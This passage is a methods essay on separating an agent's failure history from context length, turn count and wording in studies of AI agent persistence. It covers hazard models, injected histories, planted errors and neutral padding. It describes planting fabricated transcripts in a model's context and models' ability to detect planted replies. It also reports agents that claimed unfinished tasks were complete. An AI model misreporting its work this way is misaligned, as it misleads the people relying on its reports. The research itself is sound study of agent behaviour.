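# How to separate failure history from context length and prompt wording in studies of AI agent persistence

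## How persistence is measured, and why failures, length and wording rise together

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It takes an action, such as running a command or submitting an answer, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Persistence means continuing to work on a task after a failed attempt. Developers care about persistence because an agent may stop too soon and leave work undone, or keep using computing time on a task it cannot finish. Some researchers also ask whether repeated failure changes an agent's later behavior in ways that could be evidence about its welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for the system itself. For instance, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, raise the possibility that models may abandon tasks to reduce distress. They add that if distress-like text reflects genuine internal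 states, reducing it could become a moral duty.

Making an agent fail many times and watching what it does can't, on its own, show whether the failures make it stop. By the eighth failure, the agent is also reading a much longer text, has taken more steps, and has a lot of its own failed work in its context. Any of these could make it stop. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to know how a failure reaches the agent.

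### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a request to use a tool or a message to the user. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a message and asks for no further tool. (Bolin calls this entire cycle a turn. For counting failures the useful unit is smaller, and "turn" will mean one action and the response to it.)

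Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the transcript, the running record of actions and results, grows until the harness has to compress it. Context length is the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the model reads when it chooses its next action. Codex's requests are also stateless, meaning that each one carries the full history and the server does not rely on a memory of earlier requests. The model's weights do not change between steps either. An earlier failure can therefore affect the next action only through the text in the prompt and whatever the failed attempt left in the files. An experimenter can edit the agent's past by editing the text, but the history Codex sends back includes some of the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which an outside researcher cannot read or reword.

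*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) defines the decision step as the first request that contains a failed result. The agent can then repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool, or answer in text. Outcome measures classify these responses.

### What to count after a failure

The right action depends on the error, as three cases from Woo and colleagues show. If a data service is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the same request. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, the agent should change the request. If the agent is denied access because it has no key, it should stop and tell the user. After a temporary error that stayed in the tool's output, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did. A study that treats all repetition as a sign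 of being stuck would score these five models well, even though they should have repeated the call.

At least four outcomes need scores of their own.

| Outcome | What it looks like in the transcript | When it is the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting | The agent stops with the task open and without showing that nothing could work | When further attempts cost more than success is worth |
| Declaring the task impossible | The agent stops and states that no available action can succeed | When a necessary tool or permission is missing |
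| Switching strategy | The agent keeps working by a different method | When the error rules out the old method |
| Repeating verbatim | The agent makes the same call with the same arguments | When the fault is temporary and a second call does no harm |

A single score running from "gives up" to "keeps going" can hide an effect entirely. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environment of command-line tasks so that a strategy that had worked no longer did, for example by making a directory read-only. The agents that adapted poorly repeated failed approaches more often and also stopped early more often. These two tendencies shift a single score in opposite directions, so an agent that often did both would look average.

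An agent may stop early because it gives up or because it mistakes the task for complete, which is a different kind of error. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients, 1,053 runs ended incomplete. In 744 of them the agent called the finish command with required work still open, and in 219 it reached the limit on actions. The 744 should not all be counted as giving up, because agents in this benchmark often reported that the case was complete when it was not.

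Run length can also mislead because agents stop for different reasons. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), coding agents build whole software repositories. Qwen3-Thinking called the finish command within 100 turns on 49.0% of tasks, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. GPT-5 did so on only 13.4%, but on 84.5% of tasks it never called the command, because it tended to halt and ask the user whether to proceed. A log that records only when each run ended would show early stops for both models. The harness also affects run length. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, told agents to complete the task and re-prompted them each time they stopped, the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41.

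Declaring a task impossible can be the best thing an agent does. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) created infeasible tasks by hiding a tool that each task depended on. The best of nine models still wrongly continued with 23.5% of them, and continuing often used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. The infeasibility labels also need checking, because GPT-5.5 was marked as correctly completing 223 of the supposedly infeasible instances. Either another route remained open or the grading was too lenient.

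Telling a switch from a repeat requires an explicit rule. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, defines adaptation as P(a(t+1) ≠ a(t) | a(t) failed), the probability that the action after a failure differs in any way from the failed one. Its scores for "tuning" (same tool, new inputs) and "switching" (a different tool) instead measure the probability that the new action succeeds, so harder tasks lower both scores even if the agent changes course just as often. For a study of persistence, how often the agent tunes or switches is the better measure. *Agent-Diff* (2026) provides a suitable codebook, with separate labels for retrying the same action, retrying with changed parameters, switching tools and abandoning the approach entirely.

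Some changes between attempts alter only the form of an action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) counts repeated calls by exact text and again after sorting each call's arguments, so that the second count includes calls that differ only in argument order. *TEC* (2026) compared the search queries that people and models wrote in successive attempts at a question. The people's queries moved steadily away from the original question in meaning, while the models' queries changed mostly in wording. A score based on exact text would have counted each of the models' rewordings as a new strategy.

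### The hazard of quitting

The share of runs that end in quitting is a weak measure, because it rises with the number of chances to quit. The quantity to estimate is the hazard:

h(k) = P(quit after failure k | no earlier quit)

If 10 of 100 runs of a task that no agent can solve quit after the first failure, and 9 of the remaining 90 quit after the second, the hazard h(k) is 0.10 both times. If it stays at 0.10, the share still working after k failures is 0.9 to the power k. By the eighth failure, 57% of the runs have quit, even though a run still going was no more likely to quit after the eighth failure than after the first. If failures make quitting more likely as they accumulate, h(k) should rise with k, and a rising total of runs that have quit does not establish that it does.

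The denominator at failure k should include only runs that reach that failure without quitting. A run leaves the denominator once it succeeds. A run that hits the step limit is right-censored, meaning that the agent had not quit by then and what it would have done next is unknown. Since agents stop for different reasons, it makes sense to estimate separate hazards for quitting, declaring the task impossible and claiming completion. At each k, these hazards add up to the total chance that the agent stops.

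Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a model of this kind to 84,540 runs by eight language models. Their task borrowed from the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps the agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one at once, which ended the run. They turned each run into one row per step, marked the row in which the agent took the reward with a 1 and every other row with a 0, and fitted a logistic regression:

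log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + Xβ

The term α(t) gives each step its own baseline, X holds the experimental conditions, and β is the change in the log-odds of stopping associated with each condition. The same model can be used to study persistence if failure number k replaces step t and quitting replaces taking the reward.

Nothing in that task fails. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons that agents wrote just before taking the reward. Exhaustion, boredom or accumulated effort made up 10.6% of the reasons overall, but 19.7% among agents that stopped in the last six steps. Weary language can therefore appear late in a run without any failures, which makes it hard to treat as a trace of failure. The agents saw the current step number throughout. Bogdanov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models have learned how people write about self-control, but they leave open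 how much of the shift comes from the structure of the task.

### The repeated-rejection protocol

Soligo and colleagues used a simple design to study failure. They gave the model a task and repeatedly rejected its answers. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching exactly 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 on the way, though they told the model that a solution existed. Others were factual questions, questions of opinion, and requests drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Conversations lasted 3, 5 or 8 turns. Most rejections were neutral (along the lines of "No, that's not right. Try again."), but one set varied the tone.

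They tested nine models and collected 4,000 responses from each. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative expression in each response and rated it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress or breakdown). In the eight-turn puzzles, the mean score of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn runs reached 5 or higher. The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

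That large effect is on expressed distress rather than persistence. The judge is instructed not to count trying many approaches or making repeated attempts as negative emotion, so a model that keeps trying through eight turns in a calm tone scores zero. Words about giving up do count, even if the model tries again in the next line. The protocol also sent another rejection whatever the model replied, so the model could not end the exchange and there is no hazard of quitting to estimate. The advantage is that no early quitters disappear from the sample.

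The main version of the protocol cannot be used to tell which cause is at work. At turn t the model has received t − 1 rejections. By turn 8 its context contains seven rejections, seven of its own wrong answers, and a growing amount of its own distressed writing, all of which make the context longer. Soligo and colleagues saw the problem and ran some partial controls. In one, they replaced the rejections with neutral replies such as "Okay", and the distress scores stayed flat. So more turns on an unsolved puzzle are not enough by themselves to raise Gemma's distress, but these scores don't show whether the same is true of quitting.

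### Why regression cannot separate failures from length

With enough transcripts, it may seem, an analyst could enter both the failure count and the context length into a regression and let the data decide. Suppose that each failed attempt adds 400 tokens, counting the action and the error message. With a base prompt of B tokens, the length after k failures is

L = B + 400k

If the log-odds of quitting are fitted as a + bk + cL, substituting L = B + 400k gives (a + cB) + (b + 400c)k. The data can determine the sum b + 400c, but not b and c separately. If the sum is 0.2, each failure might add 0.2 to the log-odds while length has no effect, or each token might add 0.0005 while failure has no effect. It is also possible that each failure adds 0.6 and each token subtracts 0.001, so that failures make quitting more likely and length makes it less likely. All three explanations predict the same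 hazard for every run, so collecting more transcripts of this kind would not help in choosing between them.

In real transcripts, some error messages are longer than others, so a regression can estimate separate effects for failure count and length, but the estimates are imprecise. If the two have a correlation of 0.98, the variance of each estimate is about 25 times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors, and the standard errors are about five times as large. Unusually long failures also often differ from short ones in more than token count, because they contain a long error trace or an elaborate attempt. Differences in the base prompt don't solve the problem, because in ordinary logs a different base prompt comes with a different task. The experimenter therefore has to design the study so that failure count and length vary separately, before collecting any data.

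Length is only one of the things that change along with the failure count. A study of quitting or repetition has to deal with at least these:

- Context length. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, report that web agents with success rates of 40–50% on short versions of a task can fall below 10% once the same task sits inside a longer history, mainly because they lose track of the goal and get stuck in loops. Software agents in long conversations increasingly repeat tool calls that have already failed.
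- The number of turns, which can matter apart from their length, as the late talk of fatigue in the marshmallow task suggests.
- Budget cues, meaning anything that tells the agent how many steps or tokens it has left.
- The wording and placement of the feedback. Woo and colleagues found that the same error information led to different next actions depending on how the harness delivered it.
- Copying. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and seven failed calls are a pattern. *Feedback That Backfires* documents small models that repeat the very call that has just failed.
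- Changed files. Failed attempts leave half-finished edits behind, so the eighth attempt may start from a worse position than the first.
- Sensible updating. Seven failures are evidence that the eighth attempt will fail too.
- Harder tasks. The tasks that produce eight failures are not the same tasks as those that produce one.

### Selection in natural transcripts

The last of these is the main problem with existing logs of agent runs, which are plentiful and easy to analyze. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents and found that the failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average. Readers could easily take this to mean that agents struggle when they are about to fail.

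Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested that reading on 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents worked through the same 500 programming tasks. Within each agent, failed runs were again longer, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Hard tasks take more steps and also produce more failures, which can account for much of the original pattern. The same-task comparison has a different confound. Each agent attempted each task only once, so runs on the same task come from different agents, and the stronger agents may do more checking. Neither comparison isolates the effect of failure on length or of length on failure, and the direction of the association depends on which comparison is used.

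Early quitting also biases the logs, because runs that end early never reach high failure counts. Suppose half of all runs have a constant hazard of 0.30 and the other half a constant hazard of 0.05. The pooled hazard is 0.175 after the first failure but about 0.076 after the eighth, because most of the high-hazard runs have ended by then. An analyst who looked only at the pooled figures would conclude that failure makes agents more persistent, although no run's hazard changed. Task difficulty may well bias the estimate in the opposite direction if agents quit sooner on hard tasks, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

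A partial remedy is to compare runs of the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) did this with a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Within each pair, the model's ability and the task's difficulty are fixed, so runs differ only through random sampling of the model's output. A study of persistence could likewise compare a model's runs with many failures to its runs with few failures on the same task. Lee also found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, which is a good reason to score persistence separately from success.

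The remedy is partial because nobody assigned the failures at random. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could produce both of the things being compared, and drifting off course is one candidate. Once an agent had called a tool outside the set that successful runs usually share, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside that set too. Because these departures build on each other, a run with many failures has probably also drifted off course, which could itself cause the agent to quit. A run with more failures also still has a longer transcript than the run it is matched with, so the comparison doesn't control for length.

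### Confounds and mediators

Holding everything constant except the failure count controls for too much. A confound is a factor that changes along with the failure count and could produce the same behavior, so the experimenter wants to remove it. A mediator is a step on the path from failure to behavior. Suppose an agent fails, writes that it is hopeless at this kind of problem, reads that sentence at the next step, and quits. The sentence is a mediator, so an experimenter who deletes it removes part of the effect under study.

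Context length is a borderline case between a mediator and a confound. Failed attempts add tokens, so length lies on a path from failure to the next action. But successful attempts add tokens too, so length belongs with the confounds when the question is whether failure itself matters. Discouraged wording is a mediator because the agent writes it in response to failure. Sensible updating is also a mediator, since failure leads the agent to a reasonable inference about the task, which leads it to quit. Anyone interested in welfare will want to know how much of the effect that inference accounts for.

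The distinction matters for what an experiment estimates. Let Y(k, m) be the probability that the agent quits at the next step when it has k failures behind it and its own earlier commentary is m, and let M(k) be the commentary it would naturally write over k failures. The total effect of going from one failure to eight is

E[Y(8, M(8))] − E[Y(1, M(1))]

and the direct effect, with the commentary fixed at some m, is

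E[Y(8, m)] − E[Y(1, m)]

The direct effect can depend on which m the experimenter picks. If failures affect persistence only when the agent's commentary is already despairing, the direct effect is zero when the commentary is fixed at something calm, but not when it is fixed at something despairing.

In one partial control, Soligo and colleagues replaced all of the model's earlier replies with a placeholder but kept the rejections. On the impossible puzzles, Gemma's mean score then rose from 1.7 to 3.4, compared with 1.5 to 5.5 in the full protocol. Rejection has some effect without the model's own text, and the text amplifies it considerably. Subtracting one rise from the other would attribute a little more than half of the full rise to the earlier replies. That estimate deserves little weight, because the placeholder removed more than the distressed language, which is a mediator. It also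 removed the failed arithmetic and shortened the transcript, and both of these are possible confounds.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about which effect bears on welfare. The argument for the total effect is that an agent whose past is carried only as text can hardly react to failure except through text, so its own words are part of the reaction. The argument for the direct effect is that if planting gloomy sentences produces the same quitting in an agent that has never failed, then failure only prompted the gloomy text, and the quitting shows how the model continues such text. Researchers should state in advance which effect they want to estimate, because removing the agent's commentary is necessary for estimating the direct effect but invalidates an estimate of the total effect.

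## Varying the number of failures while length and turns stay fixed

An agent's past reaches it mainly as text, so an experimenter can write the failed attempts instead of waiting for them to happen. An injected history is a transcript, written or edited by the experimenter, that the model receives as its own past. The experimenter can use it to raise the number of failures while keeping context length and the number of turns the same, which avoids the problem that made the regression fail. Early quitting also no longer biases the sample, because every run reaches the decision with its assigned number of failures.

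The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the number of turns and the number of tokens in the history.
2. Write each turn in a failed version and a successful version of the same length. Error messages often run longer than confirmations, so one of the two will need trimming or filling out. Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, since the same text splits into different numbers of tokens in different models.
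3. Choose at random which turns are failures. It helps to nest the choices, so that the five failures in one condition are also among the ten in the next. Neighboring conditions then differ in five turns and nothing else.
4. Add one new turn, identical in every condition, and record what the agent does there.

Sampling many continuations from one history is easy, but they all share that history's peculiarities, so the number of different histories matters more than the number of continuations.

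### The cost of length and the cost of errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used injected histories to find out why language models get worse at simple tasks as the tasks get longer. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and replies with only the new sum. If the sum is 57 and the next word is worth −32, the correct reply is 25.

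Most of the models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would produce some of this decline, because each turn is another chance to make an error. But the models also became less accurate on individual turns as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

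Here, a turn counts as accurate if the model updated its previous sum correctly, even if that sum was already wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows why this matters. Qwen3-8B kept a ledger and had to write a counter that went up by one at each step. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's past answers, about 100 steps in, to make the counter 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Measured against the true count, the single planted error made all of those answers wrong, although the model was adding one correctly each time.

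To separate length from errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with answers in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. (A wrong sum takes up about as much space as a right one, so this task needs almost no length matching.) Let A(1) be accuracy at the first turn and A(100, e) be accuracy at turn 100 when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. The total decline then splits into two parts:

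A(1) − A(100, e) = [A(1) − A(100, 0)] + [A(100, 0) − A(100, e)]

A(1) − A(100, 0) is the drop in accuracy from a longer history that contains no errors. A(100, 0) − A(100, e) is the further drop when a history of the same length contains errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues named this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

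Length and planted errors both reduce accuracy, but their effects vary differently with model size, which is good evidence that they are distinct. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted errors grew.

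Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which makes them write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see, or that the models may reason afresh because the harness strips the thinking from earlier turns. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. This null result is hard to apply to persistence, because an agent deciding whether to go on has good reason to look back at its failures, while a model can do a sum without consulting its old answers.

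One attempted remedy was a sliding window that showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer as the window shrank. A sliding window suits this task because the next sum depends only on the last sum and the new word. The result is consistent with self-conditioning, but a smaller window removes tokens as well as errors, so the test can't separate the effect of past errors from the effect of context length. As another remedy, Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier work at every turn. Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of context sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved.

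Editing is harder when the model's reasoning is visible in the history. If the experimenter changes only the final answer, correct reasoning now leads to a wrong result, and the model may be reacting to the contradiction. When Sinha and colleagues deleted the reasoning instead, the models stopped reasoning altogether. They also generated flawed reasoning with a program, and Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned. But an error can occur in the lookup or the addition, and they concluded that controlling the type, frequency and place of every error was intractable. Agent transcripts are hard to edit for the same reason. An experimenter who changes a test result to a failure must also change the agent's next remark if it says the fix worked.

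Sinha and colleagues also read annotated transcripts of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They judged these by hand, without a comparison group of successful runs, and acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often subjective in such tasks.

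### Planted errors in newer models

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with ten models. Five turns of wrong solutions reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems by 36% on average. On spatial reasoning problems, planted answers reduced it by 37%. Gemini lost accuracy despite a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, so thinking does not always prevent the loss. A likely reason these results differ from the Qwen3 result is that Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, so each earlier answer was also a possible next answer.

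In three small open models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. This apparent dose-response effect of failure is confounded with the length of the history, because five mistakes also take up five turns and the baseline had no history. Repetition is another confound, since the models' answers became less varied even when the planted answers were correct.

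*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) comes closer to holding length constant, though only in small code models. Putting a model's own failed program in the prompt lowered its pass rate by 6.1 points, while a comparable amount of its successful code from other tasks did not lower it. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. But the failed code also came from the same task, so the drop may not be due to failure alone. A successful program for the same task can't be used as the comparison because it would give away the answer.

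None of this work measures persistence.

### From accuracy to persistence

The running-sum task requires the model to answer every turn, so it can't quit, and each answer can only be right or wrong. A model that adds less accurately after errors isn't necessarily less willing to continue. A study of persistence needs to offer an explicit way to quit on the final turn, such as a command that abandons the item. A follow-up study by Woo and colleagues comes closer to this by scoring whether agents stop when an error is unrecoverable.

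The models in the running-sum task are also never told that they failed. The user just supplies the next word, and a model can detect a wrong sum only by checking the arithmetic. Self-conditioning is thus a response to unannounced errors. A failure record contains both a failed action and a message about it, and the message might worsen later performance by making the agent more likely to give up or improve it by prompting a correction. Results on unannounced errors can't show which effect the message has.

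An agent that solves its task has nothing left to persist at, so a history that mixes failures with successes needs separate items, for example 20 puzzles with one attempt at each. The experiment then measures whether failure on those puzzles reduces the agent's effort on puzzle 21. A study of repeated failure on a single task has to leave successes out.

Finally, an injected failure should leave the files and databases an agent acts on as a real failure would have left them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents just after they had written to a database in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. They changed the message about that write to report success or failure, and separately restored the database to its state before or after the write. When the write had happened, a false failure message lowered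 the share of tasks completed from 49% to 38%. When the write had added a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after the false message and in 4% after the true one. An experimenter who only edits the message could mistake the effect of this mismatch between message and database for an effect of failure.

### Twenty turns and a third kind of turn

Suppose a history contains 20 puzzles of 300 tokens each, after which the agent may attempt puzzle 21 or abandon the session. The experimenter compares histories with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 failures. All have 20 turns and 6,000 tokens, so neither length nor turn count can explain a difference in quitting.

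The number of successes can. If F is the number of failures and S the number of successes, then S = 20 − F. Suppose the log-odds of quitting are a + bF + cS. Substituting for S gives

(a + 20c) + (b − c)F

The data determine b − c but not b or c separately. If the difference is 0.1 and 5% of agents quit after a perfect history, 28% will quit after 20 failures. This could be because each failure adds 0.1 to the log-odds of quitting and successes have no effect, or because each success subtracts 0.1 and failures have no effect. In the second case, the agents who quit lacked encouragement. The distinction matters to anyone who treats quitting as possible evidence of distress.

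The running-sum experiment also has this problem. Raising the share of wrong answers removes right ones, which a model may use as worked examples. Losing those examples could cause some of the drop that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

The solution is to replace the successes with neutral acknowledgements, such as "Answer recorded", which confirm receipt without indicating whether the answer was right. The number of failures can then vary in histories that contain no successes. Animal experiments on learned helplessness include a third group, which receives no shocks, for a similar reason. The table gives the quitting rates that each explanation predicts, assuming neutral acknowledgements have no effect of their own.

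| Failures in 20 turns | Rest are successes: either explanation | Rest are neutral: failures discourage | Rest are neutral: successes encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 28% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| 10 | 13% | 13% | 28% |
| 15 | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| 20 | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The explanations predict the same quitting rates when the other turns are successes. When the other turns are neutral, the quitting rate rises with the number of failures if failures discourage the agent, but stays at 28% if only successes matter. Researchers could estimate the effect of success in the same way, using histories that mix successes with neutral turns and contain no failures.

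The assumption about neutral turns needs checking. If each of N neutral turns adds d to the log-odds, then N = 20 − F − S and the model becomes

(a + 20d) + (b − d)F + (c − d)S

The experiment estimates how much worse a failure is than the neutral turn it replaces. If an agent takes silence as a sign that its answer was wrong, d is positive and failure looks less harmful than it is. Telling the agent in the instructions that the grader reports on a random selection of answers immediately and on the rest at the end can reduce this risk, because silence then carries no information about the answer.

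Even text that looks empty can affect results. Pakhomov and colleagues added a message stating that it contained no guidance, and matched it to an informative note in position, turn count and number of tokens. In AgentCE-Bench, where agents fill in a grid by querying tools, the message changed the share of correct entries by 0.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. In AppWorld, a similar message raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 12.1. A study of persistence should therefore test at least two wordings meant to be neutral. If their quitting rates differ, at least one of them is not neutral.

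### Dead ends against a matched neutral history

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to this design. Agents search small collections of fictional documents to answer questions such as which organization a certain curator founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer, and a second, false chain leads nowhere. Each agent starts with ten searches already in its transcript. In one condition, these searches follow the false chain. In the comparison condition, they are about unrelated people and organizations in the same fictional world, with the same number of results per search and a total length within 5% of the first condition's. The agent then has 12 tool calls of its own, and it counts as switching strategy if at least one of its own searches returns mostly documents from the chain that leads to the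 answer.

With no history, all nine models that completed the comparison switched every time. After the neutral history, eight still always switched, and Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs. After the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5% of runs. Of its total drop of 76.5 points, 13 are therefore due to the longer history and 63.5 to the dead end. Seven other models switched less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, with drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop.

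Unsuccessful work can therefore change what recent models do next, beyond the effect of length, although the change is modest in most of them. It made them more likely to stay on the wrong path, but this failure to switch could occur alongside more quitting, less quitting or no change in quitting. Also, no message told the agents that the earlier searches had failed, and the false chain supplied leads that it might have been reasonable to finish checking.

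A study of persistence should use a test item on which agents quit some of the time, even without earlier failures. In this design, eight models switched in 100% of runs both with no history and with the neutral history, so the test could have missed a small negative effect of length. Xiao and Yu also tried two and five dead-end steps, but those histories were shorter, and only the ten-step history had a neutral match. Ten-step histories with two, five or ten dead ends would show how the effect grows with the number of failures at a fixed length.

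### Histories the model would not have written

An injected history may contain text that the model would never have produced, and models respond differently to such text than to their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured output entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. In models that had been through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), entropy was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

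This could bias a study of persistence. If a capable model rarely makes the mistakes that the experimenter wrote for it, histories with more failures will also be less probable under the model, and its next action will be less predictable. Rare actions, including quitting, could become more common for that reason alone.

Some models can also tell that a history is not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether earlier replies were its own. It identified 9–35% of planted replies that contradicted its usual preferences and never rejected a genuine one. Models almost never mentioned planted replies unless asked, but they often returned to their usual preferences. A worse problem for this design is that GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to accept a coding transcript as their own if it showed a successful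 attempt. Adding failures may therefore make the history seem less like the agent's own, and the agent may react to the apparent change of author.

It is unclear how much this matters for behavior after failure. Xiao and Yu described the same earlier searches either as the agent's own work or as another assistant's notes, and found no detectable difference in switching for any model. This is somewhat reassuring, but they changed only the stated author, not the rest of the text. In multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues planted wrong options picked at random, and these errors still reduced accuracy.

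It is best to take injected turns from the model's own attempts. The experimenter can choose puzzles that the model solves only some of the time, run it many times on each, and keep real failures and successes of similar length. The experimenter also needs to inspect the raw requests. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the replayed messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that the text was not its own.

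However, a history assembled from real turns can still be unrealistic. An attempt taken from a fresh run will not mention the 14 failures that now precede it, while an agent that had experienced those failures might well have mentioned them. Researchers may also inject a history that the agent would never reach. If a model always quits by its sixth failure, testing it after 20 injected failures measures its behavior in a situation that does not arise in use.

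Xiao and Yu's exploratory live version illustrates the difference. They rigged the first five pages of search results so that the agent's own searches led toward the dead end, with no planted history. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs went on to a sixth search, and 24 of those 25 switched to the useful chain. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 23.5% after the injected history, because the dead end was shorter and the 25 runs are a selected group. Most of the live runs ended before the point where the injected version begins, and these early endings are the most important ones to count in a study of quitting. A small set of live runs should therefore accompany any injected design. Some models can only be tested live. Claude Fable 5's safety layer, for example, filters fabricated tool histories, so Xiao and Yu could not include it in the injected comparison.

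### Recent failures and runs of failures

Random placement spreads failures evenly over the history, but recency still depends on the failure count. If F of 20 turns are failures in random positions, the chance that the last turn is a failure is F/20, or 25% with five failures and 75% with fifteen. An agent that reacted only to the latest result would still quit more often as the failure count rose.

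The most recent result may affect what an agent does next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error on 8.9% of reasoning steps that followed an error and on 3.1% of those that followed a correct step. The errors were not assigned at random, so difficult stretches of a problem could account for some of the gap. Researchers who inject a history can control for the most recent result by giving the last turn the same outcome in every condition. A neutral outcome allows a condition with no failures. Ending on a failure brings the measurement closer to the hazard of quitting after a failure, but every condition then contains at least one failure.

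Adding failures also produces more consecutive failures, and these increase faster than the total. With F failures, the expected number of neighboring pairs of failed turns is F(F − 1)/20, which gives 1 pair with five failures, 4.5 with ten and 10.5 with fifteen. An apparent effect of many failures may therefore be an effect of several in a row. *Feedback That Backfires* reports that, in the small models it examines, the tendency to repeat a failed call grew by 3.33 nats when the same call had failed twice, which multiplies a small probability by about 28.

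The experimenter can separate the effect of arrangement from that of number by keeping ten failures and ten neutral turns and changing only their order. In one history, failures alternate with neutral turns and the last failure is at turn 19. In another, all ten failures fall in turns 10 to 19. The latest failure is equally recent in both, so a difference in quitting points to clustering, although the clustered failures are also more recent on average. A third history, with the failures in turns 1 to 10, helps separate clustering from recency because it has the same unbroken run of failures, followed by ten neutral turns in which their effect could fade.

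The research question determines which arrangement should get the most runs. A block of consecutive failures best imitates an agent stuck on one task. Scattered failures are more like a working session on tasks of mixed difficulty, where an agent that skips one task may just be moving on to the next.

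## Padding the context with neutral text

An agent stuck on one task has no successes to fill out its history, so its transcript is much shorter after two failures than after eight. The experimenter pads the shorter transcript with neutral text, which reports neither success nor failure, until both have the same number of tokens.

Suppose agents quit in 10% of runs after two failures, in 14% after two failures plus filler, and in 30% after eight failures. With Q for the quitting rate, the rise splits into two parts:

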